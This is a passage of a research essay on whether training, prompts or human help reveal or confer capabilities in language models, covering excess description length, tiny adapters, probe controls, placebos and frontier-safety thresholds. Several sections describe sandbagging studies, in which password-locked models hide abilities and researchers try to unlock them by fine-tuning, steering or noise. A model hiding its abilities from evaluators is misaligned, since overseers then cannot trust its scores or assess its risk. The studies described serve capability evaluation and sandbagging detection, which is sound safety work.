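The other predicted difference is in how much a small set of parameters can absorb. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's own parameters and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, called an adapter. An adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, once it has absorbed too much for its size. Donoway and colleagues put this threshold at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with 10,000 parameters, that would be 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and more than 10,000 bits for teaching.

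An adapter reaches its limit sooner when the model already has the capability. Donoway and colleagues attribute this to elicitation requiring less information, so the threshold depends on the task as well as the adapter's storage capacity. They leave open both the thresholds' exact values and the theory behind them.

Other measurements suggest that the thresholds are not universal. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise which identifiers, such as book ISBNs, belonged to a set. The model could hardly have worked out an arbitrary set on its own, so this was teaching, yet the adapters stored only about 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning could store 3.95 bits per parameter.

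The figures from these two studies don't contradict the thresholds, because the studies measured memorised content, whereas EDL counts only what carries over to new examples. But the studies do show that bits per parameter depend heavily on what the model is learning and which parameters it can change. An evaluator who measured 0.2 bits per parameter could not tell from that number whether the training had revealed or conferred a capability.

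### Capability from a handful of parameters

An evaluator can also limit in advance how much information training can add, by allowing it to change only a few parameters. If changing 100 parameters of 32 bits each is enough to produce a capability, the change contains at most 3,200 bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95 percent of it. Across many tasks and model families, a logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed.

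In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced TinyLoRA, a method in which a few trained numbers control fixed, random adjustments throughout the network. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the school-level word problems mentioned earlier. Training 13 parameters raised the model's accuracy from 76 to 91 percent. Those parameters took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, as much as 26 letters of plain text.

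Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold a mathematical education. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, perhaps by getting it to write longer solutions. This is plausibly elicitation, but the size of the gain is less certain. In a second set-up, with harder training problems and untrained scores taken from another team's evaluation, the same model went from 88.2 to 91.8 percent on GSM8K, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. Some of the failures behind the first set-up's 76 percent baseline may therefore be ones that a better prompt would have fixed.

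The harder tests are more convincing. Across six benchmarks, including GSM8K, tuning 13 parameters raised the model's average score from 40.3 to 50.1 percent. Full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2 percent, so tuning 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of that gain.

#### The training method and the model

The number of parameters needed depends on the kind of training. With reinforcement learning, 120 parameters were enough for 95 percent on GSM8K. When Morris and colleagues trained the model on written solutions instead, it reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120. They argue that written solutions contain a lot of irrelevant detail, with nothing to mark which parts matter. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each attempt conveys at most one bit, but that bit is always about success.

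The model family matters too. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and that training fewer than five parameters hardly improved the Llama models. They note that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. If so, a small update might have exposed memorized material rather than a general ability to reason.

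Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, used TinyLoRA on ten models and compared reinforcement learning with a guided search for the best parameter values. With two trained parameters, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter base model scored 4.9 points higher on GSM8K after the search than after reinforcement learning. For the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models of similar size, the two methods' scores were within 0.2 points of each other. This is consistent with so small an update doing little for those models, though the comparison does not show this directly. Some of Qwen's capabilities are evidently very easy to unlock, but the method is not a general test of whether a model has a capability. Llama reached 85 percent on GSM8K with 500 trained parameters, so a failure with four does not show that a model lacks a capability.

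A small update can also take a lot of work to find. On GSM8K, Morris and colleagues made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem, so the program checked about 90,000 attempts to set the 13 numbers. Kulkarni and colleagues showed that their guided search can need far fewer attempts when there are so few numbers to set. Their program tries a setting, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next setting. When the models always wrote their most probable text, the search needed about 2,000 attempts, on average over the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to pass the accuracy that reinforcement learning reached after 101,000. The number of bits in an update is therefore a poor guide to the data or computing power needed to find it.

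### The shortest program that does the task

Prompts, training examples and trained parameters are all ways of adapting a model, and their lengths in bits can be compared. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, do this by treating each of them as part of a computer program. They define the complexity of a task $T$ for a model with parameters $\theta$ as the length of the shortest program that can use the model and reach a score of $\delta$:

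$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

The program might contain a prompt, the numbers in an adapter, or training examples that it uses to fine-tune the model when it runs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compressed the prompts and examples with the model's own predictions, much as Alice does with her labels. They didn't count the standard software that every such program shares.

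This measure fits the working definition in the second section when the budget of permitted help is all programs of at most $b$ bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cutoff for $b$, so they reported the best score at each program length.

Some of the programs were very short. On GSM8K, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent, but a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. A 3,992-bit program raised a translation score for the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4. The models must already have contained almost everything needed for these gains, because half a kilobyte can hold little information about arithmetic or French.

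Reaching a model's best performance could take far more information. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its maximum of 67.6 percent on GSM8K. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, enough to store a new set of parameters at 16 bits each. A model can therefore need little information to reach one level of performance on a task and far more to reach a higher one, so a claim about revealing or conferring a capability should specify the level.

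Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after their developers' post-training. After post-training, programs of about 10,000 bits were enough to reach most of the available performance. Part of that change may be because the developers had included GSM8K training problems in the post-training data.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly. Researchers can only find programs that work, and a shorter one may exist. Finding a short program therefore shows that a capability is within easy reach, but failing to find one does not show that the capability is out of reach. The program's length also does not measure the work needed to find it, and the same is true of the 13 parameters.

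### What an EDL value cannot settle

An evaluator can calculate EDL directly from the losses, without having to find the shortest program. But its value depends on the training procedure. In the ten-label example, a model that already had the capability could have produced the slow model's losses if its learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the parameters, was too low. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as informative, because procedures differ in efficiency, and advise using the same procedure when comparing results. That makes comparisons fairer, but a procedure that suits one model may work badly for another. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each update size and kept the best.

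Random variation is a problem with small training sets. If the loss on each label typically varies by about one bit, the sum of ten losses varies by about three bits, which is more than the fast model's EDL of 1.8 bits. With 1,000 labels, the error per label shrinks to about 0.03 bits. An evaluator also has to fine-tune the model at several dataset sizes to see whether the curve rises, which takes many examples and permission to train the model. Expert-written examples of a dangerous task may be scarce, and outside testers often have access only to a model's answers. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from labels, so applying it to reinforcement learning would take further work.

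EDL also cannot assess a single hint, because a hint involves no training and so produces no learning curve. The evaluator can estimate how many usable bits the hint supplied, as in the previous section, but a single estimate has no rise or fall to interpret.

A low EDL is ambiguous by itself. It may mean that the training revealed a capability, but EDL is also zero when the labels are random or when the model already does the task perfectly. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator also needs the model's scores before and after training.

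| EDL | Change in score | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low before and after | The model learned nothing that carries over to new questions |
| Low | High before and after | The model was already showing the capability |
| Low | Large gain | Training revealed a capability or supplied a small missing piece |
| High | Large gain | Training conferred a capability or was inefficient |
| High | Little or no gain | The model predicts the labels better but does not get more answers right |

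The case in the last row can happen in practice, because better predictions do not always produce better answers. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on as few as 29 examples of reasoning written by the model DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions became better at predicting held-out text, but their reasoning scores improved only slightly or got worse, so measuring only their loss would have overstated their progress.

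Gains in rare skills are also easy to overlook. If training lowers a model's loss by 5 bits on each dangerous question, but only 1 percent of the test questions are dangerous, that gain adds only 0.05 bits to the average improvement per question. An evaluator who cares about the dangerous questions should measure them separately.

The hardest case to classify is a large gain with a low EDL, because the information a model lacks can be small. Suppose a model can carry out every step of a task but doesn't know the 20-bit access code it needs, and every training example uses the same code. The first label takes 20 bits to encode and the rest take almost none, so EDL per example falls from the start, as it does in elicitation, even though the model had only about one chance in a million of guessing the code before training.

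Training conferred this capability by the standard of Li and Liu, who ask what a model can practically reach in a limited number of attempts. Judged by the amount of information involved, it looks like elicitation. The two criteria agree when a model lacks a whole language but disagree when it lacks one fact. To settle such a case, an evaluator has to check what the examples contained and whether the model, or the person using it, could have found that fact without them.

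## Control conditions and transfer tests

When excess description length is inconclusive, an evaluator can often learn more by changing one part of the test and rerunning it. They can give the same help to a different model, remove the useful content from the help, or withdraw the help and ask the model something new. Each change tests one explanation of the model's success, and each can mislead in a different way.

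### Lessons from probes

Language researchers faced this problem when they began training probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations and predicts a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A high score may mean that the network already represents parts of speech, or that the probe learned them from its own training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on a meaningless version of the task. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The network could not have learned these tags beforehand, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

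On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a simple linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A larger probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes scored almost the same on real tags, but the larger one could have scored nearly as high by memorising words, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Control tasks are still a standard baseline, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but a control score reflects the probe alone only if the network contributes nothing to the control task. This assumption can fail because a pretrained network makes words easy to tell apart, which helps with any task that has a separate answer for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that worked through a prompt and found that it scored 74.48 percent on random tags. This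 made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way.

A control also has to preserve the shortcut the evaluator suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's reasoning would produce a correct answer when transplanted. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled versions.

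### Learning or recalling

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked whether prompts can teach as probes can. They tested BERT, an early language model, on facts such as where Dante was born. BERT got 31.1 percent right with hand-written prompts and 48.6 percent with prompts that a program had tuned on hundreds of other facts of the same kind. The tuning facts did not overlap with the test, so BERT seemed to have known the extra facts before the tuning.

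But the tuning facts contained patterns. A word-counting classifier trained on those facts, with no language model involved, got 24.6 percent of the test right. It had learned that a car's name often includes its maker's, and that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. The tuning program even found prompts that drew some correct answers from a copy of BERT with random parameters, which contained no factual knowledge.

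Zhong and colleagues then separated the facts that at least one of three controls could predict from those that none could. The controls were the word-counting classifier and two versions of BERT fine-tuned after resetting some or all of their parameters. The tuned prompts raised the score from 41.5 to 75.6 percent on the facts a control could predict, and from 24.3 to 33.0 percent on the rest. Much of the 34-point gain could therefore be learning. The 9-point gain is better evidence of recall, but it isn't conclusive because the tuning facts may contain patterns that all three controls missed.

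An evaluator can test a helper's contribution the same way, by giving it to a program far too simple to have the skill. If the program can get the answer from the help, the help contains it. When the help is partial solver code, for example, the evaluator can run the code alone and see how far it gets. This test catches only complete leaks, as does showing a model the helper's message without the question.

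### The same help for a model that lacks the skill

A better comparison gives the help to a second model, $M_0$, which lacks the skill but is otherwise like the model under test, $M$. In the notation used earlier, the difference between their gains is

$$\Delta = [s(M,T,h)-s(M,T,h_0)]-[s(M_0,T,h)-s(M_0,T,h_0)].$$

Suppose that help raises $M$'s score from 5 to 65 percent and raises the score of $M_0$, which lacks the skill, from 5 to 50 percent. The help was enough to produce a 45-point gain without the skill, so the other 15 points of $M$'s 60-point gain are evidence of a capability that $M$ already had.

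The 45 points are harder to interpret, because an equal gain shows that the help was sufficient but doesn't show that $M$ needed it. If a helper tells both models that the answer is 8, both will get it right, even if $M$ could have worked it out on its own.

The choice of $M_0$ matters a great deal because a network with random parameters lacks the ability to use help as well as the skill. Zhong and colleagues found that an older method of tuning prompts got no correct answers from a copy of BERT with random parameters. On the real BERT, the same method found prompts that produced the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time for six kinds of fact. The random copy had therefore understated how much the prompts could teach. A smaller or older model has a milder form of this problem, because it may fail to benefit from a hint that would have taught a stronger model.

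In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came closer to a matched pair. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same general data, with or without documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. The filtered models did poorly on questions about that biology but kept their general abilities. They also resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, whereas a few hundred training steps can usually undo safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so for them such a prompt confers a capability they lack.

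Such pairs are expensive because researchers have to train both models from scratch. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) took a similar approach with medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities that appear only in models too large for the researchers to train. A body of knowledge is also easier to filter out than a general skill such as planning, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

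### Help with the content removed

A placebo keeps the form and length of the help but removes its useful content. If the placebo works as well as the real help, the content was unnecessary, and the gain must come from something else, such as the format of the prompt, a second attempt or a capability the model already had and needed little prompting to use.

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, applied this to small coding models trying to repair their own failed programs. Help counted as useful information only if it beat both no help and a placebo of the same form. On 40 difficult tasks, with four attempts at each, the model passed the visible tests on 10 when the prompt described patterns in its errors, and on 12 when the prompt had the same structure without that content. This gives no reason to think that the error information helped, though the gap is too small to show that the placebo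 was better, and İşcan cautions that the experiment does not prove the two equal.

Random rewards can serve as a placebo control for reinforcement learning. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that training with correct rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, while training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they could not have taught the model mathematics. The gain from random rewards probably came from something already in the model, but that may have been memorised problems rather than mathematical skill. When shown the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete the text of 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Random rewards did little for Llama, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer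 contest.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of one model on identical attempts with identical random rewards and got different results, so at least part of the effect depends on the model being trained. Random rewards might therefore be a way to test what a model already contains.

A placebo can fail as a control because it can change a model's answers. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) showed a model several candidate solutions to a problem, then replaced them with solutions to other problems of about the same length. Of the 192 wrong answers the model gave with this placebo, 104 matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at UK AISI tried unrelated prompts, such as Bible verses, on models that might be hiding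 their abilities. Some of these prompts raised the scores of honest models as much as serious elicitation attempts did, and different models responded to different prompts, so a test needs more than one placebo.

Small samples are another problem. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested model judges, which were right 47.9 percent of the time with real explanations, 45.8 percent with placebo explanations and 45.0 percent with none. With 240 judgments for each kind of explanation, the 2.1-point gap between real and placebo explanations could easily be chance. Detecting a gap that size reliably would take roughly 9,000 independent judgments per condition.

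Even if a model performs much better with real help than with a placebo, the difference shows only that the content of the help mattered, not whether it drew out a method the model could already use or supplied a new one.

### A helper with the wrong answer

Suppose the evaluator falsely tells a helper that $2^{1003}$ leaves remainder 13 on division by 101. If the model then answers 13, the answer almost certainly came from the helper, just as tests with mismatched pictures showed that facilitators were producing the messages in facilitated communication. If the model gives the correct answer, 8, despite the helper's false information, that is strong evidence that it already had the capability.

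The wrong answer has to be one the model would rarely reach alone, and the helper has to believe it. A strong model acting as the helper may notice that 13 is wrong and quietly steer the model being tested towards 8, while a person who knows about the deception may give less convincing help.

A model that follows the helper may only be deferring to it, as with the faulty recipe for finding remainders. This comparison can therefore show where an answer came from without showing what the model could have done alone.

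### Models that hide what they can do

Evaluators rarely know whether a model had a capability before the help, so they have no answer key for their own methods. Researchers make one by training password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model when it does not. The password contains nothing about the task, so the performance it unlocks was already there. The evaluator then tries to recover that performance without the password. The share recovered is

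$$R=\frac{s_{\text{help}}-s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}}-s_{\text{locked}}}.$$

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that fine-tuning on one good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer is much less informative than a full solution. When the researchers had no good solutions and could only reward correct attempts, reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability. It worked less well in mathematics because the weak model that the locked one imitated was so bad at the subject that there were few correct attempts to reward.

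Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B, though less accurate than they were with the password. They could not have copied this extra accuracy from Llama 7B, so it is good evidence of a capability they already had. It isn't conclusive, because a model can sometimes learn a rule from examples with scattered errors and then apply it more consistently than the model that produced the examples.

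The results for other methods are mixed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden capabilities, but steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, could not. On code generation, it reports, only fine-tuning worked. Le, Tan and Williams-King partly overturned the finding on steering. They found the direction in which a model's activations differ between honest and poor performance, and set the activations to the honest value along it. On eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this closed 94 to 101 percent of the gap on multiple-choice questions. On three models from Hofstätter and colleagues' study, it closed 99, 94 and 44 percent.

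Le and colleagues ran two controls with every result. A change of the same size in a random direction had to fail, and the intervention had to not impair an honest model. The method added no information about individual questions, so teaching is unlikely to explain the improved performance. However, the method needs a few examples of the model performing honestly, which the researchers could get in these experiments by using the password.

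Password-locked models may be too easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour into the model on purpose, so it was probably easier to elicit than a neglected skill would be. In a small experiment with models that learned the lock from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples.

### Why these tests cannot measure false credit

Every password-locked model already has the capability, so any help that makes it succeed counts as revealing that capability, even if the same help would have taught the task to a model that knew nothing about it. Testing only on these models is like assessing a medical test only on people who have the disease, which shows how many cases the test misses but not how many healthy people it would wrongly diagnose.

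Suppose, with invented figures, that some help makes 95 percent of models with a hidden skill succeed, and that a tested model is equally likely to have the skill or lack it. If the help also works on 5 percent of models that lack the skill, a model that succeeds had the skill with 95 percent probability. If the help works on 40 percent of models that lack the skill, that probability falls to 70 percent, and if it works on 95 percent of them, success is no evidence of the skill. Testing only models with the hidden skill would produce a 95 percent success rate in all three cases.

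A recovery rate well above 100 percent is one warning sign that a score gain reflects more than recovered hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues tested a password-locked model called Oak, which hid its ability in hacking contests. The password raised its score by 13 percentage points, but fine-tuning on one solution by a stronger model raised it by about 36. The additional gain of about 23 points did not come from removing the lock. Training may have taught Oak something, or it may have fixed ordinary failures that the password did not fix. The procedure also kept the version of the model with the largest gain, which favours lucky runs.

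The same study comes closest to testing for false credit. One team prepared two models that hid capabilities and three that did not, and a second team had to tell them apart. Using prompts, transcripts and probes, the second team classified one of the five correctly. When it could also fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single solution fully recovered the hidden capabilities, though the team ran out of time to try this on one model, Oak, during the exercise. But the same training also raised the score of a model that was not hiding capabilities by 10 points on difficult science questions.

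That increase wrongly suggested that the honest models were hiding ability, when nobody had trained them to underperform. But they may still have had abilities that ordinary prompts failed to bring out and that training could have revealed. To measure false credit, researchers would need models that lack the skill, behave like the locked models before the help, and use the help equally well. Yew, one of the honest models, partly met these conditions. It was a weak 8-billion-parameter model padded to look larger, while Cedar, a locked model, was a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate that same weak model. Later analysis indicated that fine-tuning would probably have cleared Yew of hiding ability. But Cedar was much larger, so the two were not matched in their ability to learn.

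Another approach is to give the model help that contains no information about the task, such as random noise added to its parameters. Any rise in score should then come from disturbing whatever held the model back. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that noise raised a password-locked model's score when the password was withheld but not when it was given. Later results were weaker. Taylor and colleagues found that the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where a model was hiding its ability and 1.04 times on tasks where it was not. Some increase is expected in both cases because the method keeps the best of many noisy runs. Le and colleagues found that noise failed on all eleven models they tested.

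### New items after the help has gone

A transfer task requires the same skill as the original task but not the content of the help. After telling a model that $2^{1000}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 101, an evaluator could ask for the remainder when $3^{604}$ is divided by 61. The same method solves this problem without using the earlier statement. Since $3^{60}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 61, so does $3^{600}$, and the remaining factor, $3^4 = 81$, leaves remainder 20.

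A transfer test works only if something persists after the help ends. If the evaluator clears the conversation after a hint, a new question is just another unaided test. If the conversation stays in place, the model can still read everything the helper wrote, so the new questions must be ones the earlier text doesn't answer.

Transfer tests are good at exposing copying. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on one recorded game of tic-tac-toe against a program that always made the same replies. Most scores rose to nearly 100 percent, because a model could succeed by repeating the recorded moves. An evaluator could change the program's replies to check whether a model was only repeating those moves.

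### Facts that cannot teach one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a transfer test that can rule out teaching as well as copying. They wanted to know whether unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, deletes facts or only hides them. They split a set of facts at random, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. The facts were meant to be independent, so that learning the year of one event would not help predict the year of another. If the model recovers the facts it was not retrained on, they must still have been in its parameters.

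For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on the untaught facts returned to at least 88 percent of what the original model scored after the same retraining. The unlearning methods had therefore hidden most of the information without removing it. The ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 70 percent on four-option questions, a ratio of 88 percent would mean recovering about 81 percent of its above-chance performance.

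Zhong and colleagues showed that supposedly independent facts can contain shared patterns, so a test that retrains a model on some facts and measures its accuracy on others needs a control. Deeb and Roger invented names and gave them random birth years. They then took a model that had never learned any of these birth years and trained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the remaining names was at most 31.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. In another experiment, they taught a model the birth years and then trained it to hide some of them, which lowered its accuracy on those to 35 percent. Retraining it on part of the hidden set raised its accuracy on the rest to 83 percent.

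A failure to recover the facts is harder to interpret. With two of the unlearning methods, the models recovered less than 35 percent of their accuracy on birth years they had learned through fine-tuning. The unlearning may have removed the facts, or it may have hidden each one separately, so that recovering one did not help recover the others. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) addresses a similar ambiguity by distinguishing stored facts from known ones. It counts a fact as stored if the model can complete the text that states it, and as known only if the model can also answer questions about it however they are phrased.

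This design does not extend to skills, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. Programming problems are not independent in the way birth years can be, because practice on one problem can teach something useful for another.

### Transfer in both directions

When the capability is a skill, transfer does not show that the help revealed it, because newly taught skills also transfer. A student who has learned long division from ten problems should be able to do an eleventh. Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning an honest 8-billion-parameter model on one programming solution raised its score on a set of reasoning problems by 10 points, as much as training on a reasoning problem did. They concluded that transfer between tasks was not diagnostic of hidden ability.

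A revealed capability can also fail to transfer. Cedar hid its abilities on many tasks, and training on one science question raised its score in hacking contests by 17 points. Oak hid only its hacking ability. Training on a reasoning problem improved its reasoning by 7 points but did not improve its hacking, even though unlocking it with the password proved that it had the ability. By contrast, Greenblatt and colleagues found that in models with a separate password for each subject, training on one subject often unlocked others. Transfer seems to depend on what was blocking the capability and how many tasks the block affected.

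A transfer test is more informative when the evaluator also runs it on a model that lacks the skill. If the same training helps both models on new items, the training can teach the skill. If it helps only the model under test, and the other model learns equally well in general, the training probably revealed a skill the tested model already had.

| Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
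|---|---|---|
| A placebo works as well as the help | The content of the help was unnecessary | Whether extra attempts or memorised answers explain the gain |
| The help works and a placebo does not | The content mattered | Whether it reminded the model or taught it |
| A simple program succeeds with the help alone | The help contained the answer | What the model could do without it |
| The model repeats the helper's wrong answer | The answer came from the helper | Whether the model could have found the right one |
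| The model is right despite a wrong helper | The model had the capability | How reliably it succeeds |
| A model lacking the skill gains as much | The help is enough to confer the skill | Whether the tested model needed it |
| The gain disappears on new items | Copying, or a narrow capability | Which of the two it was |
| The gain carries over to new items | More than copying | Whether the help revealed the skill or taught it |
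| The gain carries over to independent facts | The model already had the facts | Whether the facts are truly independent |
| Only the tested model's gain carries over | The help revealed a capability | Whether the other model could use the help equally well |

These comparisons can classify the case of the 20-bit access code, which EDL could not. After training, the model succeeds on new tasks that use the same code, so an ordinary transfer test would suggest that it had learned or recovered a general skill. But the model fails if the evaluator changes the code in the tasks, and if the training examples contain a different code, it enters that one just as confidently. This shows that the model could already carry out the steps and learned the code from the examples.

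## When the distinction changes a safety decision

An attacker who already has the 20-bit access code doesn't care whether the model could have guessed it. This suggests a general argument that safety decisions need not depend on whether assistance reveals a capability or confers one.

According to the argument from available help, a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what harm people could do with it, and those people will use whatever help they have. If an evaluator gives the model the same help, the assisted score estimates what those people could achieve, whether the skill came from the model or from the help. Under the working definition, this help belongs in the budget.

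Developers' own rules mostly follow this reasoning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which models need extra safeguards, says that tests should approximate what a likely attacker could extract. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best supporting software available. They also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to publish its parameters. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August 2026. OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds to Astra in September.

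The argument is sound if a misuser could supply the same help, but often they could not. For example, an evaluator can use an answer key to pick out the one good attempt among many, but a misuser without the key would need another way to check the results.

A threshold may also concern what a model does without human help, which a score obtained with a human helper does not measure.

Another reply, from Donoway and colleagues, is that capabilities needing little help spread more easily. Once somebody posts a general instruction that unlocks a capability, anyone can use it, but if a skill takes thousands of expert-written examples, only people who have those examples can add it to a model. This reply is only partly right, because a short piece of missing information, such as the access code, can spread just as fast as a general instruction. How quickly a capability spreads depends on how long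 the help is and how well people guard it, as well as on what the model had already learned.

The source of the missing part affects which safeguards can work. If a general instruction is enough, the developer has to protect the model itself, through refusals or restricted access. If the model needs a particular dataset or a rare expert's plan, keeping those out of reach also reduces the risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly recommends aiming safeguards at the specific barrier that AI weakens.

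### A novice with a model

A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold and gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background.

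A test of this threshold should compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. Participants should be allowed to ask their own follow-up questions, search the web, try repeatedly and use prompting advice they could find online. An expert can write that advice, as long as it is general and participants get it before they see the task.

An expert who rewrites a participant's prompt halfway through the test spoils it. So does a supervisor who points out which of the model's answers is wrong, because a novice may not be able to spot the wrong answer alone. Giving the same help to the groups with and without the model does not fix this. If supervisors get everybody past the hardest step, both groups may succeed, and the comparison will understate what the model contributed.

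CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 34 percent of the model group would have. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing multi-stage work. Those models are now old, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows why a score for written protocols should not be used as a substitute for measuring laboratory success.

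### An expert with a model

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such a team might have, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes.

Such a team can write plans, correct mistakes, supply code and choose between attempts, so the test should include all of these kinds of help. Partial solver code like the code OpenAI gave o3 would be fair if the team could have written it. Help from someone who has read the solution to the test item would spoil the test, because a real team would be working on an unsolved problem. Help from a world-leading specialist would also spoil it, because the threshold is about whether the model can replace one.

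The team might also succeed without the model, so evaluators have to test the team alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that the team alone solves 30 percent of the tasks, the model alone solves 5 percent, and together they solve 45 percent. Access to the model adds 15 percentage points to the team's score, which evaluators couldn't calculate from the assisted score alone. It hardly matters here whether the experts taught the model some of what it used, because the risk has gone up if the team can do more with the model than without it. The argument from available help is therefore most convincing in this case.

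### A model acting alone

METR's example protocol for autonomous systems covers models that can complete harmful tasks "without humans being the bottleneck". A person may still start the process by stealing a model, fine-tuning it and giving it a goal. The model may also hire or manipulate people.

A test of this case can therefore include tools, general instructions, prior fine-tuning on other tasks, and any human help the model obtains by its own efforts. It should not include a person who knows the task and answers the model's questions, gets it unstuck, or picks which run to score.

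OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind to Astra. A model reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a high-level goal. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench. That score is limited evidence that Astra reaches the Critical level, because the benchmark uses known flaws and supplies the programmers' fix, which a model looking for an unknown flaw would not have.

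OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. This is much better evidence, because the test materials could not have described those flaws. Astra also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and operating system in assessments led by experts. The post gives only the results of those assessments, so readers can't tell what the experts did while Astra was working, or whether those successes count as "without human intervention".

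### What people could extract and what a model might do

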